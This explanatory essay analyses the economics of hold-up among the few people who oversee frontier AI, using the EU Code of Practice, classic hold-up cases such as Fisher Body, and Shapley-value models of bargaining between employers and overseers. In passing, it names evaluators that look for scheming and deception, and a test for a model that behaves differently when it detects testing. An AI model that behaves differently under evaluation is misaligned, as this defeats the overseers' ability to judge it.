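# Bargaining power and hold-up risk among the few people who oversee frontier AI

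## Who oversees frontier AI and why their number matters

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these systems, and a fairly small number of people oversee them. An overseer is anyone whose job is to test, monitor, approve, restrict or report on a frontier AI system. Overseers include the companies' safety and security staff, executives and directors, officials in government institutes, and members of outside groups that evaluate a model at a company's invitation.

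The field is small partly because so few companies are in it. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Union's safety rules for the most advanced models assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under them, according to their statement on the *Safety & Security Chapter*. One company can employ many safety staff. But much of the work involves unreleased models and confidential systems, so there are few places to learn it, and someone who has learned it at one company will not automatically know how another works.

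### The four tasks of oversight

Oversight consists of testing a model, watching it in use, deciding whether to release it, and reporting problems. The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) includes all four tasks as commitments, which companies can voluntarily sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act.

Testing means finding out what a model can do and what it tends to do, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. Safety staff at the company run these tests, and companies also commission outside groups. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) name three of these groups in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*: METR, which looks for dangerous capabilities; Apollo Research, which looks for scheming and deception; and Irregular, which measures models' skill at cyberattacks. Government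 institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, also run tests.

Monitoring a model in use is closer to ordinary security work. Staff log activity, look for abuse, control who can reach unreleased models, and guard the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that monitoring has to start during training because an AI system could get out of control before release, whereas an aircraft becomes dangerous once it flies.

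Senior executives, under the board of directors, decide whether to release a model. Companies that sign the Code commit to determining whether a model's risks are acceptable, and to deciding on that basis whether to keep developing it, put it on the market or use it.

Before a model goes on the EU market, a signatory sends a report on the model's risks to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for general-purpose AI. If the model later leads to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the company has two days from learning of the model's involvement to file an initial report. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Employees can also go to the authorities themselves, and under the Code, not retaliating against them counts as one sign that a company has a healthy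 risk culture.

Campos and colleagues divide responsibility for risk among roles borrowed from older high-risk industries. A risk owner is a manager who is personally responsible for one particular risk and makes the decisions about it. They use "oversight" narrowly, to mean the board's checks on senior management's risk decisions. The audit function consists of people inside or outside the company who test whether the safeguards work and can challenge a decision without having to get along with the team that made it. They also want a chief risk officer, an executive who runs the risk process and argues with the risk owners but makes no risk decisions.

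The Code contains much the same division. Its example arrangement assigns ownership of the risk to executives such as the head of research or the head of product, and bars the executive who monitors them from running the business that creates the risk. This matters for bargaining because the person best placed to stop a release may also have the most reason to ship it. Reporting lines are supposed to offset this conflict of interest. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers consider a "three lines of defense" scheme, in which the research team answers to the chief executive, while the risk managers and internal auditors answer to the board.

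Few companies have documented these roles. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the safety frameworks of 12 companies. The median score for risk governance is 20%, with Cohere lowest at 7% and Anthropic highest at 49%. Eight of the 12 scored zero on having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero on internal audit. These scores rate documents, and somebody may well do the work without the title, but then it is hard for outsiders to tell how many people do it or who would take over. Research has not filled this gap either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the field stage by stage but leaves out monitoring, reporting and governance to keep the project manageable.

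Demand for overseers is meanwhile rising. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed with the US administration that each will form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and to aim for a review by an independent board committee. The pledges are voluntary, but they mean that six large companies are recruiting from the same small pool to the same deadline. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which would add to the demand.

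### Authority, knowledge and access

Counting overseers can mislead, because authority, knowledge and access are different things, and each can rest with a few people. Authority is the right to decide whether to release a model, hold it back or shut it down. Knowledge is the ability to do the work and judge the result. Access is the practical ability to reach the model, its weights, the logs or the confidential findings. Someone can have the job title without having access, and the Code requires management to allocate "access to information and knowledge" to the people responsible for risk, as a resource alongside staff, money and computing power.

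A board's risk committee has authority but may have little technical skill or information of its own. Under the Code, such a committee can be responsible for overseeing a company's entire risk process, and at a smaller company that responsibility may rest mainly with one director. The director doesn't have to be able to run tests, and depends on what the staff report. Campos and colleagues warn that when managers at each level have reasons to report good news, only a small fraction of the relevant information may reach the top.

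David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, is an example of someone with knowledge but without authority. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports his resignation. 凤凰网's Chinese-language *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) adds that he led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier releases. Someone who has done that work knows why the thresholds were set where they are and which doubts were left out of the published text, but the work does not confer the power to decide whether a model is released. Colleagues may have shared much of what Robinson knew, so his case shows what such knowledge consists of better than it shows how few people had it.

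Access without authority is the most common combination, since ordinary research staff have it. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI fired three employees on 1 October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company's complaint concerned what they had done with information they could access, not any power to approve a model. OpenAI's grounds are in dispute. According to 凤凰网, Joshua Achiam, who had left the company in July, objected that it had not disclosed what kind of information was involved.

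Companies can replace authority, access and knowledge at very different speeds. A board can vote to move authority to another person in an afternoon. An administrator can grant or cancel access about as fast, unless a security check comes first. Knowledge takes longer because a replacement has to learn it, so when someone can't be replaced in time, the most likely reason is what they know.

### Four premises and two conclusions

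The worry that a few overseers could hold a company or a government to ransom rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Only a few people can do some of the oversight work in time.
2. Someone who is able to pay or concede would lose a great deal if those people stopped.
3. Nobody can write down their duties fully in advance.
4. They would use this position, or others would use it through them.

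They can therefore extract concessions such as money, a say over policy, a delayed release, or silence about a mistake. Economists call it hold-up when one side uses the other's dependence, after the other has committed itself, to demand better terms than the two had agreed.

**Scarcity.** The number of people who can do a task depends on how soon it is due. If an able newcomer could learn the job before the deadline, the employer can replace a missing overseer, and an overseer's threat to stop work is weak. Otherwise, only people who already know the job can do it. A key person is someone whose sudden absence would seriously damage the work because no one could replace them in time. When an incident report is due in two days, almost no newcomer could learn the job in time. Testing allows more time, but not much. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of one major model release roughly every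 110 days, so a successor who needed six months to learn a company's test systems would miss one or two releases.

Gomez and colleagues also compare how far different kinds of audit depend on rare skills. Auditing the model itself takes scarce AI safety specialists. Auditing the systems around the model, such as logging, access controls and incident response, mostly takes ordinary IT and security auditing skills, and auditing governance needs hardly any special technical tools. They judged this rather than measured it, but it seems right, and it means that scarcity affects model testing more than oversight as a whole.

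**Loss to someone who can pay.** The argument is weaker here, because the people who lose most when a tester stops work may be the public, who have no part in the bargaining. The company may lose nothing, or may even be relieved. It loses only if something it wants has to wait for the tester, and that depends on the rules. A signatory of the Code owes the AI Office a report before its model goes on the market, and can delay the report by at most 15 business days, under certain conditions. Anyone whose work is essential to that report can therefore hold up the company's revenue. Stan points out that the White House pledges, by contrast, set no deadline for auditors to finish. An auditor who quit might embarrass the company, but the pledges wouldn't require it to delay a release. The rules that make oversight effective therefore also give individual overseers bargaining power.

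Some of an overseer's duties cannot be specified in advance, so the employer cannot write a contract that covers all of them and sue over any shortfall. For example, Campos and colleagues call for open-ended red teaming, in which experts attack a model without a fixed list of dangers in order to find ones nobody has foreseen. A contract cannot specify which unforeseen dangers a tester must find, and it is hard to prove later that the tester held back. An agreement with gaps of this kind is called an incomplete contract. Other duties can be specified. The Code lists nine items that a company must track and report after a serious incident, and a manager can check a draft report against them. The premise that contracts are incomplete, like the one about scarcity, is therefore most plausible for testing.

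**Willingness.** The last premise concerns what people want, which is the hardest to settle from organisation charts. There is some evidence that scarce staff use their position. Curi describes a small group of elite researchers with "enormous leverage over their employers", some on pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and quotes employees who say they helped move OpenAI away from resisting regulation. But those researchers are valuable mainly because they build models. People who test models for danger may have far less leverage, because losing one perhaps doesn't set a company back as losing a star researcher does.

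It can be hard to tell whether an overseer is refusing to approve a model to get a flaw repaired, which is part of the job, or to get a raise, which is hold-up. The two refusals can look identical from outside, and an overseer with mixed motives may not be sure which it is. The risk also does not depend on overseers themselves being bad. The Code's definition of insider threats covers spies who have infiltrated a company as well as disgruntled employees, and an outsider who bribes or frightens an honest tester can exploit the tester's position without having to get the job.

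Scarcity alone means that oversight can fail when these people leave, whatever their motives. They may retire, fall ill, change employers or die without trying to extract anything. Robinson's resignation is at most an example of this kind of loss, since he criticised OpenAI in public after quitting, when he had no labour left to withhold. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reported that Robinson proposed "layers of redundancy" for releases of frontier models.

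A company that rightly trusts its overseers completely has no hold-up problem, but it still faces the risk of losing one of them. The two problems also need different remedies. A large retention bonus might stop a tester from leaving for a rival, but it wouldn't help if the tester were in a car accident. Other testers would also learn from it how much a threat to leave is worth.

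## What hold-up is, with a worked case

A threat to leave is only as strong as the loss it would cause the other side. Economists first worked this out for machines and factories in the 1970s and 1980s, while trying to explain why some companies buy their suppliers instead of signing contracts with them. Most of the reasoning also applies to people, with the large exception that a company cannot buy a person's skill as it can buy a supplier's factory.

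### How an agreed price comes apart

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates hold-up with a printing press. The press's owner installs it for a publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and spreading out its purchase price adds $4,000 a day, so the owner just breaks even. Once the press is installed, the owner could get only $1,000 a day by moving it elsewhere, or $3,500 from a second publisher nearby. The first publisher can then claim that business is bad and cut the payment to a little over $3,500. The owner will accept because the money for the press is already spent, and the publisher gains almost $2,000 a day.

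Installing the press was a specific investment, meaning spending or learning that is worth much more inside one relationship than outside it. The quasi-rent is the value that would be lost if the relationship ended and each side took its next best alternative. It differs from a monopoly profit because any number of printers could have competed for the job beforehand, and the dependence began when the press was installed. Oliver Williamson, an economist who developed much the same theory in the 1970s, called the result "ex post small numbers opportunism", in which one side exploits the fact that few alternatives remain after the deal.

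The press owner can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper without a press tonight has no edition tomorrow, so the owner can ask for more than $5,500 and claim that a breakdown or high maintenance costs forced the increase, which the publisher would struggle to disprove. Klein and colleagues suggest that this may be why newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who plan further ahead and can use a press anywhere in the country, generally don't.

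Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, explain why a better contract may not prevent hold-up. They assume that the important decisions are too complicated to describe in advance, although they become easy to describe once circumstances are clear. Their example is a contract for a fixed number of copies of a book, with no clause about a second print run. If the book sells well, both sides can see that a second run would be profitable, but they have to negotiate a new deal for it. The printer, who owns the press, can refuse to run it, and so gets more of the profit than if the publisher owned it. Grossman and Hart call the powers listed in a contract "specific rights" and all the others "residual rights", which belong to the owner of the asset.

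In their model, the two sides always reach a new bargain, because both know what is at stake and renegotiating costs nothing. The harm comes earlier, when people invest less because they expect to lose part of the return. Klein (2009) writes in *Asset specificity and holdups* that the lost share is often half in theoretical models.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) illustrates this underinvestment with a chef on a luxury yacht. Learning a new cuisine would cost the chef 100 and would be worth 240 to the only customer, a tycoon. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon, expects a third of the 240, or 80, and doesn't learn. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef can replace the skipper and expects half, or 120, which is enough to make learning worthwhile. Under the skipper's ownership, a net gain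 of 140 is lost because the chef anticipates the bargain, even though nobody breaks a promise.

Real negotiators know less than the ones in the model, so their talks can also stall. When a release or a report has a deadline, the delay may do more harm than the price they finally agree on.

### Which oversight duties a contract can fix

The third premise of the hold-up argument is that nobody can write down overseers' duties fully in advance. This is true of open-ended testing but not of routine reports. A contract can fix a duty only if someone can describe it beforehand and an outsider, such as a judge or an arbitrator, can tell afterwards whether the employee did it.

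Plenty of oversight work passes both tests. A contract can require a safety lead to run a listed set of tests before each release, keep logs, hand over passwords and give three months' notice. It can't usefully require her to judge correctly whether an odd result is a fluke, or to tell executives frankly that the evidence is thin. Handover is a mixed case, because the employer can demand twenty pages of notes but can't check that they include what her successor will need.

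Some duties can be described only after the company has hired someone. Suppose a model is found to behave differently when it detects a test, and the company wants a new experiment within two weeks. Anyone could write the task down by then, but only one employee can do it in time. She knows this, and she can ask for new terms, like the printer with the second run.

Even a complete contract might not prevent hold-up. Klein and colleagues point out that a press owner can threaten to remove the press, even though this would be illegal and a court might forbid it, because the newspaper would lose money straight away. Urgent oversight work has the same problem. A serious incident report due in two days is about as well specified as an oversight duty gets, yet no lawsuit would finish before the deadline. The argument therefore needs only a weaker premise, that the employer can't enforce the duty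 in time, and for urgent work that may be true however carefully the lawyers drafted the contract. But the employer has a defence that the newspaper lacks, because a manager who has the facts can write a rough report without the specialist.

### A safety lead's threat, in numbers

Imagine a company with a release worth $100 million if its safety lead finishes the testing on time. If she leaves, a replacement finishes late and the release is worth 70, with the replacement's pay already deducted. She could earn 5 elsewhere, and her agreed pay is 8. (All figures are invented and in millions of dollars.)

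On the agreed terms the company keeps 92 and she gets 8. If she left, the company would get 70, a loss of 22, and she would get 5, a loss of 3. The quasi-rent is the sum of the two losses, 25.

A few weeks before the release, she tells the company that she will leave unless it pays her more. Any pay between 5 and 30 leaves both sides at least as well off as parting would. An equal split gives each side what it would get by parting plus half of the 25 they gain by staying together, so she receives 17.5 and the company keeps 82.5. Her threat more than doubles her pay and costs the company 9.5. The equal split is a convention, and her actual pay would depend on which side was more patient and whether the company thought she was bluffing.

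The table shows how the result changes with each side's alternatives.

| Situation | Company's value without her | Her outside option | Quasi-rent | Her pay under an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a late replacement | 70 | 5 | 25 | 17.5 |
| A trained deputy | 93 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| A late replacement, and a rival offers her 25 | 70 | 25 | 5 | 27.5 |
| Release without her costs the company nothing | 100 | 5 | None | No leverage |

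A trained deputy cuts what she can get from 17.5 to 6. That is less than the 8 the company promised her, so now the company has a reason to reopen the deal, since it would make 93 with the deputy and only 92 with her. (The deputy could make demands too, and bargaining among three parties is more complicated.)

If the safety lead was going to stay anyway, the release is worth 100 with or without a deputy. The deputy only moves 11.5 from the safety lead to the company, yet the company would be willing to spend up to 11.5 on a deputy who never does any of the work. Klein and colleagues count this kind of standby spending among the costs of hold-up, because it uses real resources to improve one side's bargaining position. A deputy also serves as insurance. If the safety lead falls ill when she is needed, the deputy saves the company 23, so a one-in-ten chance of that would justify spending 2.3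 even if the safety lead were entirely trustworthy.

Hold-up can lead the company to underinvest before the safety lead knows its systems. Suppose that training her would cost the company 15, and that without training she would be no more use to it than the late replacement. Training raises the two sides' combined income from 75 (70 for the company and 5 that she earns elsewhere) to 100, so it creates 25 at a cost of 15. But the company expects her to demand 17.5 once she is trained, which would leave it with 82.5, only 12.5 more than it would get without training anyone. It won't spend 15 to gain 12.5, so the two sides miss a joint gain of 10.

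She stands to gain 12.5 from the training, so she could help to pay for it by accepting lower pay at the start. Any pay cut between 2.5 and 12.5 would leave both sides better off, even if both expect an equal split later. Klein and colleagues discuss a similar scheme from the economist Gary Becker, in which the worker pays something at first and later earns more than the market wage. They object that either side can still try to change the later wage. That is a fair criticism of a scheme that depends on the promised wage, but here both sides gain without any such promise. Underinvestment therefore seems less likely when training is a course with a known price than when it is harder to put in a contract, such as senior colleagues taking the time to explain which results they don't trust.

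In the last row of the table, no law or customer requires the safety lead's tests, and the release earns 100 with or without them. The company would also save her pay if she left, so she has no leverage. The public would bear any harm from a missed flaw.

### Scarcity, strikes, blackmail and principle

Hold-up requires a demand that comes after the company has committed itself and goes beyond the agreed terms, so high pay alone is not evidence of it. If a rival would pay the safety lead 25, an equal split gives her 27.5, far more than she got by threatening to leave in the original case. But only 2.5 of that comes from the company's dependence on her. The rest is what her skill earns on the open market, and the company would have had to offer roughly that much to hire her.

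A strike can meet that description. Klein and colleagues imagine a peach orchard whose ripe crop is worth $400,000. The owner has already spent $300,000 and expects to pay another $45,000 for picking and $5,000 for transport. At harvest time the pickers form a union, keep other workers out, and demand $390,000. The owner is better off paying, which leaves $5,000 after transport, than letting the fruit rot. The pickers can do this only once, because the owner then stops investing in peaches. By contrast, workers who strike over a new contract after the old one has expired are bargaining over a deal that hasn't been made yet, though they may still gain from the employer's past investments. Klein and colleagues think unions can also prevent hold-up, because a lasting union can punish an employer that cheats one worker and has its own reasons to restrain a worker who might cheat the employer.

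A blackmailer threatens to do harm, usually by revealing a secret, while someone committing hold-up threatens to stop working. The trained deputy who took away most of the safety lead's bargaining power would not help against blackmail, because the safety lead would still know the secret after being replaced. Overseers may be unusually well placed to commit blackmail, since their job is to find unpublished flaws. Telling a regulator about a dangerous flaw can be entirely proper, but offering to keep quiet about it in return for money is not.

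Someone who resigns on principle costs the company the same 22 as someone who quits over pay. The difference is usually whether money would settle the matter. A safety lead who objects to releasing a flawed model would turn down 17.5 but would stay for no extra pay if the company repaired the flaw. If the company offers her money instead, it may well lose her for good.

### Remedies, and why a company cannot own a skill

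Klein and colleagues recommend common ownership for machines when the quasi-rent is large and contracts when it is small. If the publisher owns the press, there is no separate press owner to threaten it. But the employee who runs the press can still cause trouble, and the publisher has to rely on some form of contract with the employee because the law forbids owning people.

Economists disagree about how far employing someone reduces the risk of hold-up. Williamson thought that an employee was less likely than an independent contractor to hold up a company. In *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm* (1989), Oliver Hart complained that Williamson had not explained exactly how this works. Grossman and Hart had made a similar point earlier, that a supplier who becomes an employee is just as self-interested as before. In their own account, ownership gives control over assets, but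 a manager who loses that control has less reason to invest.

Hart and Moore define ownership as a single right, to keep other people away from an asset. An AI company owns its models, logs and test systems, and can lock out a safety lead who quits. That may reduce what her knowledge is worth elsewhere. Suppose it lowers her outside option from 5 to 1. The quasi-rent then rises to 29, and an equal split gives her 15.5 instead of 17.5. The company saves only 2, compared with 11.5 if it had a deputy, because locking her out makes leaving worse for her without reducing the company's need for her.

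Another reply is that one person rarely holds all the important knowledge. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, argued that a company's special know-how usually belongs to a team, and that the whole team could not normally make a credible threat to leave at once. This argument is more reassuring for a testing department of 60 people than for one of four.

Long contracts can help by making the threat expensive to carry out. Klein and colleagues suggest that a worker or union could post a bond, to be forfeited if they break the agreement, and that an arbitrator could settle disputes faster than a court. Deferred pay works similarly. These arrangements are easier to apply to someone who walks out than to someone who stays and quietly does less. Detailed contracts are also rigid, because any later change looks like an attempt to take advantage of the other side.

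The remaining remedy is the prospect of future business. An employer can pay someone more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they lose if they are caught. The safety lead's agreed pay exceeds her outside option by 3 per release, and a successful threat would gain her 9.5 once. Suppose the company would drop her afterwards. If she expected to work on at least four more releases, she would lose at least 12 (ignoring interest) and would do better to keep her word. With three more releases she would lose only 9, and the threat would pay. Someone about to retire has no future releases to lose, and Klein and colleagues mention a pension as one way to deal with this last-period problem.

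An overseer who gets a bad reputation can lose other jobs as well as this one. Klein and colleagues expect social sanctions to work best within groups whose members know one another, and there are few enough frontier AI companies for word to spread. But Klein and colleagues also note that outsiders find it hard to distinguish opportunism from a good-faith change to a contract. A safety lead who says the tests need another month may be right, and other employers would have trouble knowing whether to hold the delay against her.

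### The Fisher Body dispute

For decades the standard example of hold-up was General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body, a maker of car bodies. Langlois (2018) calls it "an omnipresent meme" in *The Fisher Body Case and Organizational Economics*. According to Klein and colleagues, the two companies signed a ten-year contract in 1919, as the industry moved from open wooden bodies to closed metal ones that needed specialised stamping machines. GM agreed to buy substantially all of its closed bodies from Fisher, so that Fisher could safely invest in the machines. To stop Fisher from abusing this position, the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6% and capped it at what other customers paid.

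Demand for closed bodies then jumped. In Klein's later account, Fisher used too much labour and refused to build its plants beside GM's, because every extra dollar of wages or transport earned it 17.6 cents. GM ended this by buying the rest of Fisher in 1926.

Several economists and historians challenged the story in 2000. Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, found that Fisher had put its new body plants between 1922 and 1925 near GM's, including in Pontiac, St. Louis, Flint and Lansing. GM had paid for the one at Tarrytown. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, found a dispute over a plant for Buick bodies, which GM wanted in Flint and Fisher wanted to keep in Detroit, 57 miles away. But Fisher had ordinary reasons to stay in Detroit, where it had its largest factory and some of its other customers. GM had also owned 60% of Fisher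 since 1919. An agreement limiting GM's votes expired in October 1924, and after that GM could have stopped any abuse without buying another share. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, concluded that the relationship before the merger "exhibited trust rather than opportunism".

In *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, Klein replied that the contract had worked for more than five years and broke down when demand surged. Coase renewed his criticism in 2006. According to Truth on the Market's *Klein v. Coase III* (2007), he essentially accused Klein of making up the story to fit the theory. In his 2007 account, Klein distinguishes a threatened hold-up from an actual one and says the companies renegotiated so that GM paid for the investment in plants. This version fits the plant locations, but it is a much weaker claim, and a threat is harder for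 historians to verify than a badly placed factory.

Even the legal force of the contract is disputed. Goldberg (2008), in *Lawyers asleep at the wheel*, argued that the 1919 agreement was never enforceable because Fisher had not really promised anything. Klein's answer, which appears in Organizations and Markets' *GM-Fisher* (2008), was that both companies believed it was binding and acted accordingly. If he is right about their beliefs, Goldberg's point matters little for the economics.

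The critics have the stronger case on the evidence about plants and voting rights, but they don't all agree on why GM bought Fisher. Organizations and Markets' *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006) lists better coordination of production and inventories, and learning through collaboration, among the rival explanations. Freeland's explanation is the most focused on key people. GM wanted the six Fisher brothers, who knew the closed-body business better than anyone at GM. It had tried to hire four of them before it bought into their company, but the brothers had refused to split up. In 1926 GM paid $136 million in its own stock for shares with a market value of $92.3 million. Alfred Sloan, GM's president, had rejected a plan to push the price down because he feared driving the brothers away.

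The clearest hold-up in Freeland's history came eight years after the merger, when the brothers were employees. They had lost a fortune in the Depression and wanted the right to buy 200,000 GM shares at $40, then the market price, because they expected the shares to rise. GM and its largest shareholder, the chemical company Du Pont, refused. In March 1934 the brothers threatened to leave together at once, and Sloan agreed to 100,000 shares. Lawyers then advised that neither company could legally grant the options, so senior executives supplied them from their own holdings. Most of the executives involved felt that the demand "was almost a 'hold up'".

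Owning Fisher's factories had not protected GM. Freeland found that the brothers had deliberately kept the body division separate, so that other GM managers knew little about it. Sloan had allowed this because he hoped that autonomy would make them loyal. Their know-how was spread across six people, but this did not protect GM either, because the six were brothers and acted together. As part of the settlement, GM released the options in three yearly portions to keep four of the brothers at work, made the two eldest retire, and put its own managers in charge of the division to learn the business. Freeland's evidence comes largely from letters by the du Ponts, whose side had to pay, and one of the letters dates from 1943, when shareholders were suing over GM's bonus plan. The brothers might have described the same events as a request for a fair share of the recovery.

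It is unclear how common hold-up is. Brooks (2016), in *The holdup game*, considers the idea well defined in theory but hard to find evidence for, and suggests that the Fisher story owes much of its fame to Coase, who drew attention to it by disputing it at a conference in 1987. Coase had doubted the importance of hold-up since 1932, when American businessmen told him that contracts could deal with it, for example by having the customer buy the specialised equipment in a supplier's plant. He also cited A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee maker of car frames. Much of its equipment was useful only for GM's cars, yet the two companies had a good relationship for decades without merging.

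Still, a shortage of known cases doesn't prove that the danger is small. In Klein and colleagues' model, people who foresee a hold-up either pay enough to prevent it or don't make the deal, so it happens only when someone misjudges the temptation. Successful precautions would leave few cases to find, but this means the theory can explain both many hold-ups and hardly any. Precautions are easier to look for, because companies that feared being held up by their overseers would train deputies, defer pay and insist on written handovers before anyone had made a threat.

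## How bargaining power changes when several people are needed

A trained deputy took away most of the safety lead's leverage in the worked case, but only because the deputy asked for nothing. A real deputy might bargain too. Economists often use the Shapley value to estimate who gets what among three or more parties. A party's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins a project, averaged over all the orders in which the parties could join one at a time.

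### One employer and several overseers

Suppose a task is worth 1 if the overseers do it and nothing if they don't, and they can't do it without the employer, who controls the model. For simplicity, suppose also that nobody has an outside option worth anything, so the 1 corresponds to the $25 million quasi-rent in the safety lead's case. With one overseer, the employer and overseer can join in only two orders. Whoever joins second makes the task possible and so adds 1. Each side therefore averages 1/2 across the two orders, the same equal split as before.

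Now suppose the employer has n overseers, any one of whom can do the task alone. The employer adds 1 unless it joins first, because then there is nobody to do the work. It is equally likely to join in any of the n + 1 positions, so it gets n/(n + 1). The overseers split the remaining 1/(n + 1) equally, so each gets 1/(n(n + 1)).

If k overseers must all consent, the project is worth nothing until the last party joins. Each of the k + 1 parties is equally likely to be last, so each gets 1/(k + 1) of the project's value.

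If the employer needs any two of three overseers, it adds 1 when at least two have joined before it. That happens when it joins third or fourth out of four, so it gets 1/2, and the overseers split the other half equally, getting 1/6 each. If it needs any m of n overseers, the same reasoning gives it (n + 1 − m)/(n + 1).

| Overseers the task requires | Employer | Each overseer | Overseers together | Absences the work can survive |
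|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Either of two | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Any one of three | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Both of two | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| All of three | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Any two of three | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Any three of five | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1/2 | 2 |

Backups reduce the bargaining power of each overseer and of the group. Giving a second overseer a veto also reduces each one's share of the quasi-rent, from 1/2 to 1/3, but it raises the overseers' combined share to 2/3. On a quasi-rent of $25 million, the company would give up $16.7 million instead of $12.5 million. A company that adds a second signature because it distrusts the first signatory may therefore pay more.

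Under a two-of-three rule, the employer gets half, the same as with a single overseer, and work can continue if one person is away. But during that absence, both remaining overseers have to consent. The employer's share then drops to 1/3 and each of theirs rises from 1/6 to 1/3, so the employer has good reason to fill a vacancy quickly.

Two people can be backups for each other on one task and each hold a veto over another. If either can run a test but both must sign the results, the company has a strong bargaining position during testing and a weak one when it needs their signatures.

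### Why a spare overseer still gets something

One of two interchangeable overseers gets 1/6 even though the task would go ahead without her. *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts* (Stole and Zwiebel, 1996) explains this with a model of a company whose employees can quit or renegotiate their pay at any time before the work begins. The company can dismiss them just as freely, but it has no time to train anyone new. Each employee and the company split equally what they gain by staying together.

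If one of two interchangeable overseers left, the company would depend completely on the other, who could then claim 1/2 of the total value. The company pays the spare overseer to avoid this. Let w be each overseer's pay, set so that the company and the overseer gain equally from the overseer staying. The company keeps 1 − 2w with both overseers and 1/2 with only one, so w = (1 − 2w) − 1/2, which gives w = 1/6. If both overseers have to consent, the company gets nothing after one leaves, so w = 1 − 2w, which gives w = 1/3. Both results are again the Shapley values.

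*Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts* (Stole and Zwiebel, 1993), an earlier draft of the theory, gives a shortcut for calculating the company's profit. The profit is the average of what the company would make with no employees, one employee, two employees and so on up to its full staff, if it could pay them all only what they could earn elsewhere. For the two-of-three rule, those amounts are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the company's profit is 1/2.

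The draft also explains why a company might hire people it doesn't need. In one example, the first employee produces 6, a second adds only 1, and either could earn 2 elsewhere. Hiring the second is wasteful because she would produce more somewhere else. But a single employee would bargain her pay up to 4, leaving the company 2. With two employees, each gets about 2.33 and so does the company, so it hires the second to hold down the first one's pay.

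For a small oversight team, this predicts that a company will train more people than the work requires if any one of them can do it alone, but will resist adding people whose consent it needs. Stole and Zwiebel find that companies prefer methods in which the first few employees produce most of the value, even if another method would produce more in total. An AI company might therefore choose a test that one person can run over a better one that takes four specialists.

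The shares also depend on the order of the talks. *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values* (Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio, 2018) showed that the sequence of negotiations Stole and Zwiebel described doesn't produce the Shapley values, as they had believed it would. If the company has to settle with each employee before turning to the next, those earlier in the queue get more. Giving them a raise costs the company less than the full amount, because it lowers the pay of those who settle later. The talks do produce the Shapley values if anyone who rejects the company's counteroffer goes to the back of the queue. A manager negotiating with several overseers would therefore do well to keep all the talks open at once.

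### When overseers act as one

All these shares assume that each overseer bargains alone. Overseers can also agree to bargain together, and whether they gain from this depends on how many of them must consent. Two overseers who could replace each other get 1/3 between them if they bargain separately. If they unite, the employer faces one indispensable party, and they get 1/2. Two overseers who must both consent already get 2/3 between them separately, so uniting would reduce their share to 1/2.

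Stole and Zwiebel's draft has the same result for labour unions. Two employees produce 6 together and have no other job to go to. If the first adds 4 and the second adds 2, the company keeps 3.33 when it bargains with each separately. If the first adds 2 and the second adds 4, it keeps 2.67. The company keeps 3 in both cases if it bargains with a union, so it would rather deal with a union when its employees are worth more together than separately.

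The effect of partial collusion depends on how many overseers are needed. Under the two-of-three rule, two overseers who unite get 1/4 each instead of 1/6. All of their gain comes from the third, who is no longer needed and gets nothing, while the employer still gets half. When any one of three will do, two who unite gain nothing. They still get 1/6 between them, while the one who stayed out goes from 1/12 to 1/6. Each overseer would therefore prefer that the other two unite. The six Fisher brothers stayed united against GM in 1934, but six colleagues who were strangers before they were hired might not.

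*Effects of Group Size and Communication Availability on Coalition Bargaining* (Murnighan and Roth, 1980) tested a game with the same structure as an employer with several backups. One player owned a right shoe and each of the others owned a left shoe. A pair sold for 100 points, and the players had to agree on how to divide them. The players were 250 students in groups of three to seven. Each group played ten rounds, and half of the groups could exchange written messages. The table gives the average points won by the owner of the right shoe.

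| Owners of left shoes | Shapley value | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7 | 67.8 | 57.7 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 80.5 | 77.2 |
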